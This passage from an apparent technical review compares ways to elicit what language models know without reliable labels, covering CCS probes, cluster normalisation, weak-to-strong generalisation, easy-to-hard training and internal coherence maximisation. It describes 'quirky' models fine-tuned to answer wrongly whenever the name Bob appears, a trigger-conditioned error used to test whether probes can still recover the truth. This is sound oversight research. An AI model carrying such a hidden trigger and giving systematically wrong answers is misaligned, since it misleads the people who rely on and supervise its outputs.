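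The prompt's wording changes the scores of both zero-shot prompting and CCS, while the supervised probe scores 81% with all three prompts. With the default prompt, CCS recovers (66 − 72) / (81 − 72), or −67%, of the gap between zero-shot prompting and the supervised probe. With the professor prompt, it recovers (76 − 65) / (81 − 65), or 69%. A researcher who tried only one of these prompts could report that CCS was worse than zero-shot prompting or that it closed most of the gap, depending on the prompt.

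### Removing the distraction

Cluster normalisation changes the step that failed to remove "Banana" and "Shed". Laurito and colleagues first average the two activations in each pair. Truth pushes the two texts in opposite directions, so it should largely cancel out of the average, while the added word, which is in both texts, remains. They then cluster these averages, which should separate banana prompts from shed prompts, and normalise each group separately. Within the banana group, the combined feature that misled the probes is present in every "positive" text and absent from every "negative" one, so subtracting the group's averages removes it.

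In the random-word test, cluster normalisation raised CCS from 53% to 77% and PCA from 51% to 81%. With Alice's stated opinion, it raised CCS from 56% to 77% but barely helped PCA. In that test, CCS went from recovering −12% of the gap above the zero-shot floor of 59% to recovering 69%. Even after normalisation, the 77% CCS accuracy in the random-word test was below Mistral's zero-shot accuracy of 86% on the same kind of reviews without the added words. On the other models, cluster normalisation usually helped in the random-word test, and CCS gained more from it than PCA did in the Alice test, except on Phi-2, where it made the probes worse.

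Cluster normalisation did not change the effect of wording on CommonClaim. This is because the method can remove a feature that is the same across a group of questions, such as an added word, but a character's beliefs vary from question to question, much as the truth does. Laurito and colleagues acknowledge that their method does not distinguish what a model knows from what it would attribute to someone else.

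### Whether real data contain such distractions

Farquhar and colleagues concede that a feature as drastic as "Banana" or "Shed" at the end of a film review is unlikely in a real dataset. They answer in the companion post that real data may contain patterns nobody has noticed, such as questions that all begin with either "What" or "Why". The way people phrase a question may also reflect a misconception they don't know they have.

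The prompt experiments support this answer better than the planted words do, because the researchers took the professor prompt verbatim from earlier work. *Ground-Truth Label Imbalance Impairs the Performance of Contrast-Consistent Search* shows that an uneven split between true and false answers can also impair CCS, without any planted distraction. Canavan and colleagues built misleading features and unbalanced labels into test datasets in 2026.

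It is less clear how often natural data mislead a probe. Laurito and colleagues generally found smaller effects than Farquhar and colleagues did, even with standard normalisation. Every model in these experiments dates from 2024 or earlier, so the effect sizes may not carry over to current models, though the theorems do not depend on the model.

Burns had a different defence. He accepted that features other than truth could satisfy the same consistency conditions, but expected only a few, so someone could list the candidates and identify the model's knowledge with a small amount of extra information. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this because representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people would help a model predict internet text. Each set of beliefs would satisfy most consistency conditions that the model's own knowledge satisfies. Adding conditions might therefore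 rule out "Banana" and "Shed" without ruling out any of these sets of beliefs.

There is little direct evidence on how many candidates exist. Roger ran CCS repeatedly, requiring each new probe to be at right angles to all the previous ones, and found at least 20 probes with similar accuracy. A CCS co-author replied that the 20 might all sort statements into the same two groups, which would make them one feature for practical purposes. Another of Roger's experiments fits that reply: when he removed the single direction from the average false statement to the average true one, the accuracy of both CCS and supervised probes fell to about 50%.

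Farquhar and colleagues tested whether CCS would find the beliefs of a group, using statements that implied a political stance associated with mistaken beliefs. They found only inconsistent probes with low accuracy. They suggest several possible reasons, including a bug and a model too weak to notice the pattern, and most of the researchers remained 90–95% confident in their hypothesis. The experiment does not support the claim that a model represents the beliefs of many such groups. There is much better evidence for the smaller claim that a label-free probe can detect a single feature more salient than truth instead of truth itself. That claim is enough to make a high score on ordinary data an unreliable sign of knowledge.

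The team thought it more than 95% likely that CCS would not directly help with alignment in practice, and 70% likely that the wider family of label-free consistency methods would not. They said they would reconsider if someone found an objective way to tell whether the model's own knowledge is among the features a method recovers.

### Models that answer wrongly for Bob

All of these experiments changed only the text, whereas Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) changed the model in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned eight base models on each of 12 datasets to produce 96 "quirky" models. Each model learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a systematic error when it contained Bob. In the addition task, Bob accepts a sum as correct only if its first digit is one too high. In the sentiment task, he calls a review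 positive if it contains any word from a list of positive words.

This design tests elicitation well because the right answer and the model's output differ in a known way. The hardest version trained a probe only on easy questions with Alice in the prompt and tested it on hard questions with Bob. It imitates a situation in which people can check easy answers but not hard ones, and the model has started to answer the hard questions wrongly.

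Mallen and colleagues scored the probes by AUROC and reported how much of the gap between a floor and a ceiling each one recovered. The ceiling, 0.87, came from a probe trained on correct labels in Alice's prompts. The floor, 0.53, came from a probe trained on Bob's labels in Bob's prompts and scored against the truth. The best method, a supervised logistic regression probe on contrast pairs, recovered 75% of the gap in the hardest version, with an AUROC of 0.79, and 89% when the test did not involve a step from easy to hard questions. CCS and PCA each recovered 54%.

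The share recovered fell to 15% for CCS and 36% for PCA when the probes were trained on all the data at once, including the hard questions and Bob's prompts. This happened even though correct labels were used to choose between each probe's two readings. A co-author of the CCS paper had argued, in reply to Roger, that overfitting matters little because a label-free method can always train on the hard questions themselves. In these models, doing so made the probes much worse. A likely reason is that the difference between Alice and Bob is a salient feature, so mixing their prompts planted a distraction.

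Varied prompt wording was also harmful. On Mistral 7B, replacing the single prompt template with a random choice from a varied set cut the share recovered by CCS from 67% to −1% and by PCA from 59% to 6%, while logistic regression on contrast pairs fell only from 87% to 83%. Ending every prompt with "Is the statement factually correct?" brought CCS back to 52% and PCA to 64%.

Some of the fractions behind the average are very unstable. On a dataset about capital cities, the floor was 0.89 and the ceiling 0.93, because the models had not learned Bob's errors well. CCS recovered −668% of this gap, an AUROC of about 0.62. The researchers averaged AUROC across datasets before calculating the overall fractions so that such cases would not dominate.

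Quirky models are still artificial in that fine-tuning on Alice's correct answers may make the truth easier to find than it would be in a model not trained on the task. But the experiment showed, as ordinary accuracy scores had not, that supervised probes that did well on Alice's questions sometimes switched to Bob's errors when his name appeared, particularly when they read the later layers. CCS and PCA rarely did, so their accuracy on Alice's questions was a good guide to their accuracy on Bob's, although it was low on both. Mallen and colleagues concluded that the main advantage of the label-free methods was that they tended to ignore whose name appeared, and that a supervised probe with the same tendency might do better than either kind of method.

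## Weak-to-strong generalisation and the performance gap recovered

The quirky-model experiments assumed that people could at least label the easy questions correctly. In December 2023, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues, an OpenAI team whose first author had also led the work on CCS, studied what happens when the labels contain errors. To imitate people supervising a model more capable than themselves, they trained a large language model on labels from a much smaller one and tested whether the large model could outperform the small one. They called this weak-to-strong generalisation. Other researchers adopted their measure for it, performance gap recovered (PGR), and *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) still starts from PGR and the same three models and extra loss.

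### Three models and a fraction

To make the weak supervisor, the researchers fine-tuned a small pretrained model on gold labels for half of a dataset, then had it predict the answers for the other half. In the language tasks these weak labels are probabilities, such as 0.7 for "yes", so they include the supervisor's uncertainty. The strong student is a much larger pretrained model fine-tuned on the weak labels, and the strong ceiling is the same large model fine-tuned on gold labels. All three answer the same test questions, and

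PGR = (student − weak supervisor) / (ceiling − weak supervisor)

A student that copies its supervisor, including its errors, has a PGR of 0. If the weak labels only indicate which task to do, and the student does it using abilities it already has, PGR can approach 1.

In one image recognition experiment, the supervisor was AlexNet, a 2012 image classifier that classified 56.6% of the test images correctly. The students were linear probes on two larger networks trained on unlabelled images. On the smaller of these two, the student scored 60.7% and the ceiling was 63.7%, so PGR was 4.1 / 7.1, or about 58%. On the larger one, the student scored 64.2% and the ceiling was 74.9%, so PGR was 7.6 / 18.3, or about 42%.

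The second student classifies images better by 3.5 points and would be the better choice for that task, but it has the lower PGR because its ceiling is 11.2 points higher. The lower PGR is correct as a measure of elicitation, since training on AlexNet's labels left more of the larger network's ability unused.

### Language tasks, chess and reward modelling

The main experiments used base models from the GPT-4 family, the largest trained with about ten million times as much computation as the smallest. The researchers tested them on 22 language datasets, which they turned into yes-or-no questions with roughly equal numbers of each answer. Even with very weak supervisors, the students recovered more than 20% of the performance gap, and the largest students often recovered more than 50%.

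Results were less consistent on chess puzzles, where the models read the moves of a game and had to find the best next one. PGR was close to zero with the smallest supervisors but could exceed 40% when the supervisor was nearly as large as the student. For a given supervisor, larger students had lower PGR, the opposite of the pattern on language tasks. The researchers improved the chess results by going up in small steps, with each model labelling puzzles for a somewhat larger one. This helped only a little on language tasks and not at all on the third task, reward modelling.

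A reward model predicts which of two chatbot replies a person would prefer, and developers use it to train assistants. On OpenAI's ChatGPT data, students usually recovered only about 10% of the gap and almost never more than 20%. PGR rose by 10 to 20 percentage points when the researchers first trained the student to predict the text of the conversations, without the preference labels. This extra training also improved the model trained on gold labels, so they used the improved model as the ceiling when calculating PGR. Using the old ceiling would have overstated the gain.

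PGR also depends on how long the student trains. With unlimited data, a student that fitted the weak labels perfectly would reproduce its supervisor exactly, and its PGR would be 0. On the language tasks, stopping when gold-label accuracy peaked gave a PGR about 15 points higher than training to the end, and 10 points higher than using the weak labels to decide when to stop. Burns and colleagues described stopping by gold labels as cheating and used it only to measure this effect.

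*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's error, limited mainly by the weak model and the training objective, and recommends against training for too long. In *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Yao, Wang and colleagues (2026) analyse a simplified mathematical model in which pre-training starts the student close enough to a good solution to improve on its supervisor. The improvement then levels off at a point set by the supervisor's bias. Two papers that train for different lengths can therefore report different PGRs for the same method.

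### The confidence loss

Ordinary fine-tuning on weak labels penalises the student whenever it disagrees with its supervisor, even if the student is right. Burns and colleagues countered this with an auxiliary confidence loss, which reinforces the student's own verdicts. If f is the student's probability of "yes" and f_w is the weak label, the full loss is

(1 − α) · CE(f, f_w) + α · CE(f, f̂)

CE is cross-entropy, a penalty that grows as the student's probability moves away from the target. The target f̂ is the student's own prediction rounded to 0 or 1, and α sets how much weight it gets. The sum equals a single cross-entropy with a blended target, (1 − α) · f_w + α · f̂.

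Suppose the weak label is 0.4, leaning towards "no", but the student gives 0.8. Training on the weak label alone would pull the student down to 0.4 and reverse its answer. With α at 0.75, the value for the largest students, the target is 0.25 × 0.4 + 0.75 × 1 = 0.85, so training makes the student slightly more confident in "yes". The researchers raised α gradually from 0 over the first fifth of training, so that the student began by learning from the weak labels alone.

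On language tasks with the smallest supervisor and the largest student, the confidence loss raised the median PGR from about 25% to nearly 80%. With smaller students, it did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning. Students trained with it also repeated fewer of their supervisors' mistakes, as the researchers had hoped.

At α = 1 the weak labels would disappear, and the student would train only on its own rounded predictions. This label-free objective would resemble the confidence term in CCS, since both favour confident predictions over uncertain ones. Like that term, it could be satisfied by giving every question the same answer. CCS counters this with its consistency loss, while Burns and colleagues set the rounding threshold so that exactly half of each batch counted as "yes". ICM, a later method, requires the model's labels to obey simple logical rules.

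The half-and-half threshold relies on knowing how the answers divide, as calibrated zero-shot prompting does. It made little difference in most settings but helped significantly in a few. Related confidence losses failed when the data were highly unbalanced or there was no threshold. The loss also strengthens whichever answer the student already favours, so it could reinforce a salient feature other than truth. The weak labels give some protection against this because they steer the student towards the intended task at the start.

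### Small gaps, low ceilings and negative values

In a mathematics experiment in *How to Mitigate Overfitting in Weak-to-strong Generalization?* (2025), the weak model scored 11.4% and the ceiling was 19.6%, a gap of 8.2 points. Conventional weak-to-strong training scored 16.8%, a PGR of 66%. The best version of a new two-stage method scored 21.8%, a PGR of 127%. Because the gap was small, the 5-point gain in accuracy raised PGR by 61 points.

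Every accuracy in that table is a multiple of 0.2, as it would be on a test of 500 questions. With 500 questions, a score near 20% has a standard error of about 1.8 points, equivalent to 22 points of PGR. The results also depended heavily on a threshold in the method's first stage. That stage by itself had a PGR of 120% with the threshold at 30% and 7% at 90%. Someone without gold labels would need another way to choose the threshold.

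The 127% also shows that a gold-label ceiling can be too low, since the same model scored higher with worse labels. A low ceiling inflates PGR even when no method exceeds it. On a subset of their language tasks, Burns and colleagues found that a linear probe trained on gold labels averaged 72%, while fine-tuning on gold labels averaged 82%. If a supervisor scores 62% and a student scores 70%, the student's PGR is 8 / 10, or 80%, with the probe as the ceiling, but 8 / 20, or 40%, with the fine-tuned model. The CCS experiments used a probe as their ceiling, so CCS would have recovered a smaller share of the gap if the ceiling had been a fine-tuned model that outperformed the probe.

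Burns and colleagues almost never saw a negative PGR, but *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) found one in 11 of 19 tests on ImageNet-C, a set of artificially corrupted photographs. In these tests the supervisor labelled images unlike those it was trained on, much like a person judging work far beyond their experience.

Changing the supervisor also makes PGR hard to interpret, because it changes both the floor and the student's training labels at once. *Weak-to-Strong Reasoning* (2024) reports PGR for several weak models but concludes that the variation in PGR between them offers no meaningful insight.

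PGR also doesn't compare the student with a strong model trained directly on the few gold labels used to train the weak supervisor. *Discrepancies are Virtue* (2025) therefore adds an "outperforming ratio", which divides the error of this directly trained model by the error of the weak-to-strong student. Error here means excess risk, which is how much worse a model does than the best possible predictor. Suppose the errors are 0.20 for the weak supervisor, 0.12 for the student, 0.04 for the ceiling and 0.10 for the strong model trained directly. PGR is 0.08 / 0.16, or 50%, but the outperforming ratio is 0.10 / 0.12, or 0.83. A ratio below 1 means that training directly on the gold labels gave a better model than using the weak supervisor.

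### The supervision gap recovered

A strong model may do better than its weak supervisor before it has had any fine-tuning at all. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, saw this in their own experiments and chose a different floor. They studied easy-to-hard generalisation, which means training on easy examples with reliable labels and testing on hard ones. Nobody in this set-up supplies wrong labels. Instead, the correct labels cover only the questions that people can answer. Their measure is the supervision gap recovered (SGR):

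SGR = (easy − unsupervised) / (hard − unsupervised)

All three terms are accuracies on hard test questions. "Easy" and "hard" refer to the questions the model trained on or saw in its prompt, and "unsupervised" refers to zero-shot prompting of the same model. An SGR of 100% means that easy examples improved accuracy as much as hard ones did.

The choice between a weak-supervisor floor and a zero-shot floor can change the value a great deal. These invented accuracies, in per cent, all have the same ceiling:

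| Weak supervisor | Zero-shot | Method | Ceiling | Gap recovered above weak supervisor | Gap recovered above zero-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 70 | 75 | 80 | 75% | 50% |
| 70 | 55 | 75 | 80 | 50% | 80% |
| 60 | 70 | 65 | 80 | 25% | −50% |

The method scores 75% in both of the first two rows, and either measure can give the more favourable result. The second row resembles the base models that Wen and colleagues used, whose zero-shot answers were often no better than guessing. In the third row, the model does worse after training on weak labels than it did with a plain prompt, but PGR is still positive. Burns and colleagues report real cases of this in chess, where some students with much weaker supervisors scored below the zero-shot accuracy of a model the same size. The models had seen many chess games in pretraining, so zero-shot prompting was a strong baseline.

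For unsupervised elicitation, zero-shot performance is usually a more informative floor than a weak supervisor's score, which is relevant only to someone who has that supervisor.

### From easy questions to hard ones

Hase and colleagues tested mainly Llama 2 70B, an open base model, on four sets of questions in science, general knowledge and mathematics. They sorted the questions by difficulty, using measures such as school grade and number of reasoning steps. With about ten examples in the prompt, SGR was between 70% and 100% for every human measure of difficulty. Fine-tuning gave the same range on three of the datasets but did worse on the mathematics problems.

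The researchers suggest that easy examples elicit knowledge the model already has, however hard the question is. To check whether the examples only teach the model the format of the task, they tested trivially simple examples in the same format. Accuracy varied with the difficulty of the examples, so the format alone could not explain the result.

The "hard" ceiling is modest, however. One dataset had only 603 college-level questions, and most were needed for testing, so the researchers trained every probe and fine-tuned model on 160 examples. More hard labels might have raised the ceiling and lowered SGR. Using equal numbers of easy and hard examples was still a fair way to compare their usefulness. Easy examples were sometimes more useful, for example when 10% of the easy labels and 20% of the hard labels were wrong.

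SGR fell as the difference in difficulty between the examples and the test questions grew. On college-level science questions, prompting with 8th-grade examples gave an SGR of 74%, and 3rd-grade examples gave 57%. Results were worse in chess, where Burns and colleagues fine-tuned models on easy puzzles only. The models improved on the test set as a whole, but on the hardest puzzles they did about as well as with zero-shot prompting, or slightly worse, so their SGR there would have been around zero or negative.

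Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*, found more evidence against a broad reading of the 2024 result. They estimated how hard questions are for language models using item response theory, a technique from educational testing. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty β, such that the probability of a correct answer is

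1 / (1 + e^−(θ − β))

The researchers estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty from the published answers of thousands of models to questions in six benchmarks. A model whose ability is one unit above the difficulty of a question should answer it correctly about 73% of the time. The researchers divided each benchmark into ten levels of difficulty, fine-tuned models on one level at a time and tested them on the other nine.

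The models improved most on difficulty levels next to the one they had trained on. The gains shrank on levels further away, where performance sometimes fell below zero-shot prompting. On MMLU-Pro, a set of exam questions across many subjects, a model trained on the easiest level did well on nearby levels but quickly got worse from about the middle of the scale. Training on the hardest questions did not reliably help with easy ones either.

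Kordi and colleagues think that earlier work probably overestimated generalisation across difficulty, partly because it relied on human ideas of what is hard. Most human measures had little or no correlation with difficulty for models. The number of reasoning steps, for example, correlated at 0.49 on one set of mathematics problems and −0.08 on another. If many of the "easy" questions in the 2024 study were hard for the model, it is less surprising that they worked nearly as well as the "hard" ones. Human difficulty still matters for supervision, though, because it determines which questions people can label reliably.

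The two studies also conflict less directly than they appear to. The 2025 study reports gains over zero-shot prompting in accuracy points, not as a fraction of a performance gap. It has no score for a model trained and tested on separate questions of the same difficulty, so it lacks the ceiling needed to calculate SGR. Its models had already been trained to follow instructions, which probably left less for fine-tuning to elicit than in a base model. On ARC, a set of school science questions, training on one difficulty level almost never helped with another. A gap measured there could be close to zero, which would make any fraction of it meaningless.

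### Is unsupervised elicitation a special case?

Wen and colleagues write that unsupervised elicitation "can also be thought of as a special case" of weak-to-strong generalisation. They reason that the earlier work tries to elicit a strong model's abilities with weak human supervision, and ICM tries to do so while ignoring that supervision.

Weak-to-strong generalisation and unsupervised elicitation both assume that the strong model already has the relevant knowledge, and both treat its performance when trained on gold labels as the ceiling. The confidence loss nearly connects them, since setting α to 1 removes the weak labels. Burns and colleagues also proposed looking for unsupervised properties that the right answers should have, such as consistency with one another and salience to the model.

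The comparison is less helpful for scoring, because PGR needs a supervisor and a label-free method has none. One could treat the missing supervisor as a coin toss, which sets the floor at 50% on a balanced task. The mean accuracies from the CCS experiments would then give CCS a PGR of (71.2 − 50) / (83.7 − 50), or 63%. Its share of the gap was 40% when the floor was raw zero-shot prompting and 24% when the floor was calibrated prompting. The most literal reading of the "special case" therefore gives the highest score, because it credits a method for any accuracy above guessing.

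Weak labels also contain information that a label-free method cannot replace. Wen and colleagues built a task in which the better of two poems was always the one that mentioned the sun. ICM did no better than chance because the model had no information about this preference. A supervisor who knew of it could have conveyed it even if they mislabelled many pairs. When the model cannot work out from the questions alone what its users want, removing weak supervision makes the task impossible.

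A weak-to-strong student can learn its supervisor's mistakes, and researchers can check for this by measuring how often the two agree when the supervisor is wrong. A label-free method has no supervisor to copy, but it may settle on a salient feature other than the intended one, as CCS did with Alice's opinions. Researchers then have no supervisor's answers to compare with the method's own.

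## Internal coherence maximisation compared with gold labels

Internal coherence maximisation (ICM), which Wen and colleagues published in June 2025 and revised in January 2026, takes its training labels from the model itself. It searches for a set of labels that the base model can predict from one another, then fine-tunes the model on them. Wen and colleagues mainly compared ICM with the same model trained on gold labels. ICM came within about a point of that ceiling on two benchmarks, whereas CCS had closed only a quarter to two-fifths of the gap to its own ceiling.

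### Labels that predict one another

The researchers turn every task into claims that the model must call "True" or "False". To score the label on one claim, they fill the prompt with the other claims and their current labels, put the claim at the end, and read off the probability the model gives to that label. They repeat this for every claim and add up the logarithms. If D is the labelled set, x_i a claim and y_i its label, the mutual predictability of D is

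P(D) = Σᵢ log p(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

where p is the base model's probability. Logarithms of probabilities are never positive, so the best possible score is 0. A score near 0 means that the model can infer almost any label from the rest, which Wen and colleagues take as a sign that the labels all express a single concept.

Labels can also be predictable for a trivial reason. A base model continues patterns, so after a long run of claims marked "True" it will expect another "True". Wen and colleagues therefore subtract a penalty for logical contradictions. The function c equals 1 when two labels contradict each other and 0 otherwise, and

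I(D) = Σᵢ Σⱼ c(xᵢ, yᵢ, xⱼ, yⱼ)

The rules behind c are simple. Two solutions to the same mathematics problem cannot both be "True" if their final answers differ. When the task is to compare two chatbot replies, "A is better than B" and "B is better than A" cannot both be "True". The full score is

U(D) = α · P(D) − I(D)

where α sets the weight of predictability against consistency.

An invented example shows how the parts interact, using the claims "7 + 5 = 12", "7 + 5 = 13", "9 + 4 = 13" and "9 + 4 = 14". The second column gives the probability the model assigns to each label after seeing the other three.

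| Labels | Probability of each label | P(D) | I(D) | U(D) with α = 1 | U(D) with α = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True, False, True, False (correct) | 0.8 | −0.89 | 0 | −0.89 | −17.9 |
| False, True, False, True (reversed) | 0.5 | −2.77 | 0 | −2.77 | −55.5 |
| True, True, True, True | 0.9 | −0.42 | 4 | −4.42 | −12.4 |

The all-"True" set contains two contradictory pairs, and the double sum counts each pair twice, which gives a penalty of 4. With α = 1, the correct labels score higher. With α above about 8.5, the all-"True" set scores higher, because its advantage in predictability grows with α while the penalty stays the same. Wen and colleagues found in practice that maximising U alone left many contradictions, so their algorithm also removes them directly.

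As worded in the paper, the mathematics rule allows all four claims to be labelled "False". If the model predicted a column of "False" as easily as a column of "True", that labelling would score −0.42 with no penalty and beat the correct labels at any α. However, a competent model should give "False" a low probability after "7 + 5 = 12", which would lower the score.

CCS cannot distinguish the reversed labels in the second row from the correct ones. ICM's labels are words that already mean something to the model, so calling false claims "True" makes the labels less predictable. ICM therefore needs no test labels to choose between a set of labels and its reverse, and its score can fall below 50%.

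*Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) offers a theory of why such a search should work. It treats ICM, debate between models and repeated self-labelling as versions of one process, which favours labels with a short description under the pretrained model. Description length is the number of bits needed to encode the labels using the model's probabilities. A label with probability 0.8 takes 0.32 bits and one with probability 0.5 takes one bit, so the correct set above takes 1.3 bits and the reversed one takes 4. The paper argues that preferring short descriptions prevents overfitting, and that a pretrained model is the best available basis for this preference because it closely approximates the process that generated its training data. But that process is people writing text, so labels that agree with a common misconception may also have short descriptions.

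The same paper describes the search as unsupervised but the training pipeline around it as semi-supervised. ICM fits that description in at least one respect, because people choose the task and write the prompt that names the concept, such as "helpful and harmless".

### The search

Four claims have 16 possible labellings and 2,560 claims have 2^2,560, so nobody can check them all. ICM approximates the best set with a procedure inspired by simulated annealing, a search technique that sometimes accepts a worse solution early on to avoid getting stuck. It begins by giving random labels to a few randomly chosen examples, typically eight, and resolving any contradictions among them. Then it repeats four steps:

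1. Sample an example, which may already have a label. Unlabelled examples that share a consistency rule with labelled ones get a higher chance of selection, for instance 100 times higher.
2. Give the example whichever label the model finds more probable after reading the rest of the labelled set.
3. Look for contradictions. For each contradictory pair, try every consistent combination of labels and keep the one with the highest U, if it improves the score.
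4. Calculate the change in the score, Δ. Accept the new set if Δ is positive, and otherwise accept it with probability exp(Δ/T).

The temperature T falls from T₀ to a fixed minimum, following T₀ / (1 + β log n) at step n. If T₀ is 10 and β is 1, the search accepts a new label that lowers the score by 2 about 82% of the time at step 1, 33% at step 100, and 18% at step 2,000.

The search repairs the old labels in step 3 before judging the result in step 4, because a correct new label may contradict several wrong ones that are already in the set and agree with one another. If the new label were scored immediately, it would score badly and probably be thrown out. The search can revisit labelled examples in step 1 for the same reason.

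The number of starting labels also matters. With none, the model has no examples to infer the task from and does little better than guessing. Wen and colleagues tried labelling the whole dataset at the start, at random or with the model's zero-shot answers, but this often trapped the search in a poor solution.

ICM takes a lot of compute because each calculation of P(D) runs the model once for every labelled example. To label 128 examples, the search took 2.5 iterations per example on TruthfulQA, 3.9 on GSM8K and 2.0 on Alpaca. The paper's first version called these forward passes (single runs of the model), and the revision calls them iterations. Shrivastava and colleagues estimate that one iteration takes about 64 forward passes on average for a set of 128, so 2.5 iterations would take about 160.

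Because every labelled example has to fit into the prompt, the method also struggles with long texts. For large datasets, Wen and colleagues designed a second version that uses fine-tuning instead of prompting. The model first labels the whole dataset zero-shot. The researchers then split the data into parts and relabel each part with a model fine-tuned on the labels of the others. Within each group of related claims, they keep the most confident label and change the rest to agree with it. They then merge the parts and repeat. This version has no annealing step, and it starts from a full set of zero-shot labels, the kind of starting point from which the original search often got stuck.

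### Tasks, models and baselines

The researchers used three main benchmarks. On TruthfulQA, the model judges whether claims are true, such as the claim that San Francisco and Los Angeles get less rainfall than Boston. On a version of GSM8K, which the paper calls GSM8K-verification, it judges whether worked solutions to school mathematics problems are correct. On Alpaca, it judges which of two chatbot replies is more helpful and harmless. In that order, the training sets had 2,560, 2,560 and 2,048 examples, and the test sets had 1,000, 2,971 and 933.

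The gold labels for GSM8K partly came from another language model. To fail solutions that reach the right number by faulty reasoning, Claude 3.5 Sonnet checked the intermediate steps against the dataset's own solutions. The labels therefore include any mistakes Claude made.

The researchers compared ICM with four baselines. Two use zero-shot prompting, one with the base model and a prompt that Anthropic uses to make base models behave like assistants, and the other with the commercial chat version. The other two use gold or human labels, either as worked examples in the prompt or for fine-tuning. The prompts included as many worked examples as would fit, such as 160 for Alpaca. The researchers used the base version of Llama 3.1 8B for GSM8K and of Llama 3.1 70B for the other two tasks.

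ICM beat the chat models by a large margin, but they are a weaker baseline than they appear. Wen and colleagues write in their summary for Anthropic's research blog that, to their knowledge, the Llama chat model was not trained directly on these tasks. The gold-label model was, so comparing ICM with it shows how much correct labels would have added.

### A one-point gap

These are test accuracies in per cent. The zero-shot figures are rounded.

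| Benchmark | Zero-shot, base model | CCS | ICM | Gold labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K-verification | 48 | 67.0 | 77.0 | 78.1 |
| TruthfulQA | 60 | 63.0 | 90.9 | 92.0 |
| Alpaca | 50 | 53.0 | 68.0 | none for training |

ICM closes 96% of the gap between zero-shot prompting and gold labels on GSM8K [(77.0 − 48) / (78.1 − 48)] and 97% on TruthfulQA. The remaining 1.1 points are within the noise, because a score near 91% on 1,000 test claims has a standard error of about 0.9 points, and ICM's accuracy varied by 0.6 to 0.8 points between runs. So it is fair to say that ICM matches gold labels in these results.

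Both the floor and the ceiling are open to question, though. The floor was probably a little too low, because Shrivastava and colleagues found that removing a stray space from the end of the prompt slightly improved zero-shot accuracy. This makes little difference when ICM is already so close to the ceiling. The ceiling matters more, because their gold-label models scored about ten points higher when trained on the full GSM8K and Alpaca training sets, which are over ten times larger. If the gold score on GSM8K rose to 88%, an ICM score of 77% would recover roughly 72% of the gap. ICM might also improve with more data, but Shrivastava and colleagues did not test it on the larger sets, and the simpler label-free methods they tested mostly failed to improve.

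So the result supports a limited claim: about 2,500 correct labels gave these models almost nothing that their own labels did not.

### The comparison with CCS

CCS did much worse than ICM on all three benchmarks. The largest gap was 28 points, on TruthfulQA. The comparison has two biases that work in opposite directions.

One bias favours CCS. Its accuracy depended heavily on which layer of the model the probe read, and Wen and colleagues reported the best layer and the better of the probe's two readings, choices that both require test labels. On Alpaca, these choices may account for all of CCS's lead over chance. Random guesses on 933 comparisons would score 51.3% on average if the better reading were kept, and taking the maximum over many layers would raise this further, so CCS's 53% is no evidence that it found anything.

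The other bias favours ICM, which fine-tunes the whole network, while CCS only fits a linear probe. In the weak-to-strong experiments, fine-tuning scored ten points higher than a linear probe even when both used gold labels. The 28-point difference therefore reflects both a better way of choosing labels and a more powerful way of using them. Training a probe on ICM's labels, or fine-tuning a model on the labels CCS produces, would separate the two effects.

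Fabien Roger, who had earlier measured how well untrained probes do, tried something similar soon after the paper appeared. In a comment on Wen and colleagues' post announcing ICM, he described searching for the consistent set of labels that a probe could best predict on held-out examples. With 100 training inputs and Llama 2 13B, this method recovered about 100% of the gap on several standard true-or-false datasets, though it failed on the news-topic dataset AG News. He and his colleagues then found that CCS did about as well in the same setting, which weakened what had looked like strong support for mutual predictability.

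Shrivastava and colleagues explain why in their write-up. A linear probe can predict held-out labels well when a wide margin separates the two groups of activations. Searching for the most predictable labels therefore amounts to searching for the widest margin, and the confidence loss in CCS does nearly the same. If that is right, ICM's objective gives a probe no advantage over CCS, and much of ICM's lead in the table must come from something else, such as the fine-tuning or the text prompts. Roger later added that he had become more sceptical that mutual predictability is what makes ICM work.

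This argument has an important limit because Roger's tests favoured CCS. He used datasets on which probes usually do well, and scored the probes by AUROC with the better of two readings. On the harder Alpaca comparisons, Wen and colleagues' CCS probes found almost nothing, and a probe version of ICM might have done no better. The two sets of results are compatible if fine-tuning helps mainly where a single direction in the activations is not enough.

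### Equal accuracy, unequal labels

Training on ICM's labels nearly matches training on correct ones, although ICM's labels contain errors. Wen and colleagues tested whether this was because the benchmarks tolerate noise, in which case any labels of similar accuracy would do. They corrupted labels at random until the labels were exactly as accurate as ICM's, then used each set as worked examples for Llama base models. ICM's labels always gave substantially better test accuracy.

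The researchers suspect that ICM's labels fit the model's own understanding of the task. Suppose, as an invented example, that a model judges 80 of 100 claims correctly and believes the other 20, which are popular myths. ICM labels the 80 correctly and gets the 20 myths wrong. A randomly corrupted set of labels also has 20 errors, but on average 16 of them fall on claims that the model understands and four on the myths. The ICM labels follow a pattern that the model can learn, roughly its existing view of what is true, so after training it still judges four in five test claims correctly. The random errors follow no pattern, and 16 of them contradict the model's correct judgements. The random set also labels 16 myths correctly, which could help to correct the model, but these labels may be too few to change its beliefs.

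Label accuracy is a poor measure of how a set of labels will affect training, because two methods can produce labels that are 80% accurate and lead to quite different models. Test accuracy after training, which Wen and colleagues used for their main results, is the better measure because it reflects the effect of the errors as well as their number. The evidence for this comes from prompting with examples, though, and label noise may affect fine-tuning differently.

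The ablation can also be read as evidence of a limitation. If ICM's errors do little harm because the model would have made them anyway, the method cannot correct them. Random errors in a dataset partly cancel out when a model trains on many examples, but errors that all follow from one false belief do not. Mutual predictability would favour such errors, since each wrong label makes the others easier to predict.

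### Starting labels, consistency and model size

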